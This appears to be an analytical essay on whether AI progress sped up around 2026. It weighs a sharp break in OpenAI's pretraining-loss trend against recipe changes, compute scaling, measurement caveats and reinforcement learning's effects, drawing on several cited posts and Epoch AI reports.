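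Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A year after the break, a forecast based on the earlier line would be too high by 0.13. This is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have losses of about 0.99 and 0.91 in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

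A single recipe that follows a power law shouldn't behave like this. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. Unless the recipe improved, compute would need about seven times as many doublings per year for the loss to fall seven times as fast.

OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, so it can't separate the effect of a better recipe from that of a larger run. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the two arrived at the same time. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then released a model, codenamed Spud, that combined two years of research, and used its spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the loss hardly changed between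 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the slow period was partly a pause, and the factor of seven overstates how much progress has sped up relative to its normal rate.

The measurements have weaknesses too. The held-out dataset is small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. That change could affect the earlier losses if the figures don't correct for it. Neither problem obviously explains a sharp fall that began in 2026.

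To show how much of the improvement came from the recipe, OpenAI would need to publish each run's compute and train an old recipe and a new one at several of the same budgets. If the new recipe's advantage were the same at every budget, the scaling curves would be parallel. If it grew with compute, the new recipe's curve would be steeper. If the old recipe did better at small budgets and the new one at large budgets, the curves would cross. Pachocki expects recipes to change quickly and thinks AI may help produce a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Extending the 2026 line assumes such advances will keep arriving at the same pace.

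Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) emphasizes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response that publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among openly released reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as it does at the open frontier, an improvement that a forecast based on loss alone would miss entirely.

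Reinforcement learning may already have visibly steepened the trend in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no such change on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

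nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 change was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. On this explanation, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, when it changed its recipe. A forecaster who counted the two changes as successive doublings for the whole industry would expect progress to be twice as fast as it is.
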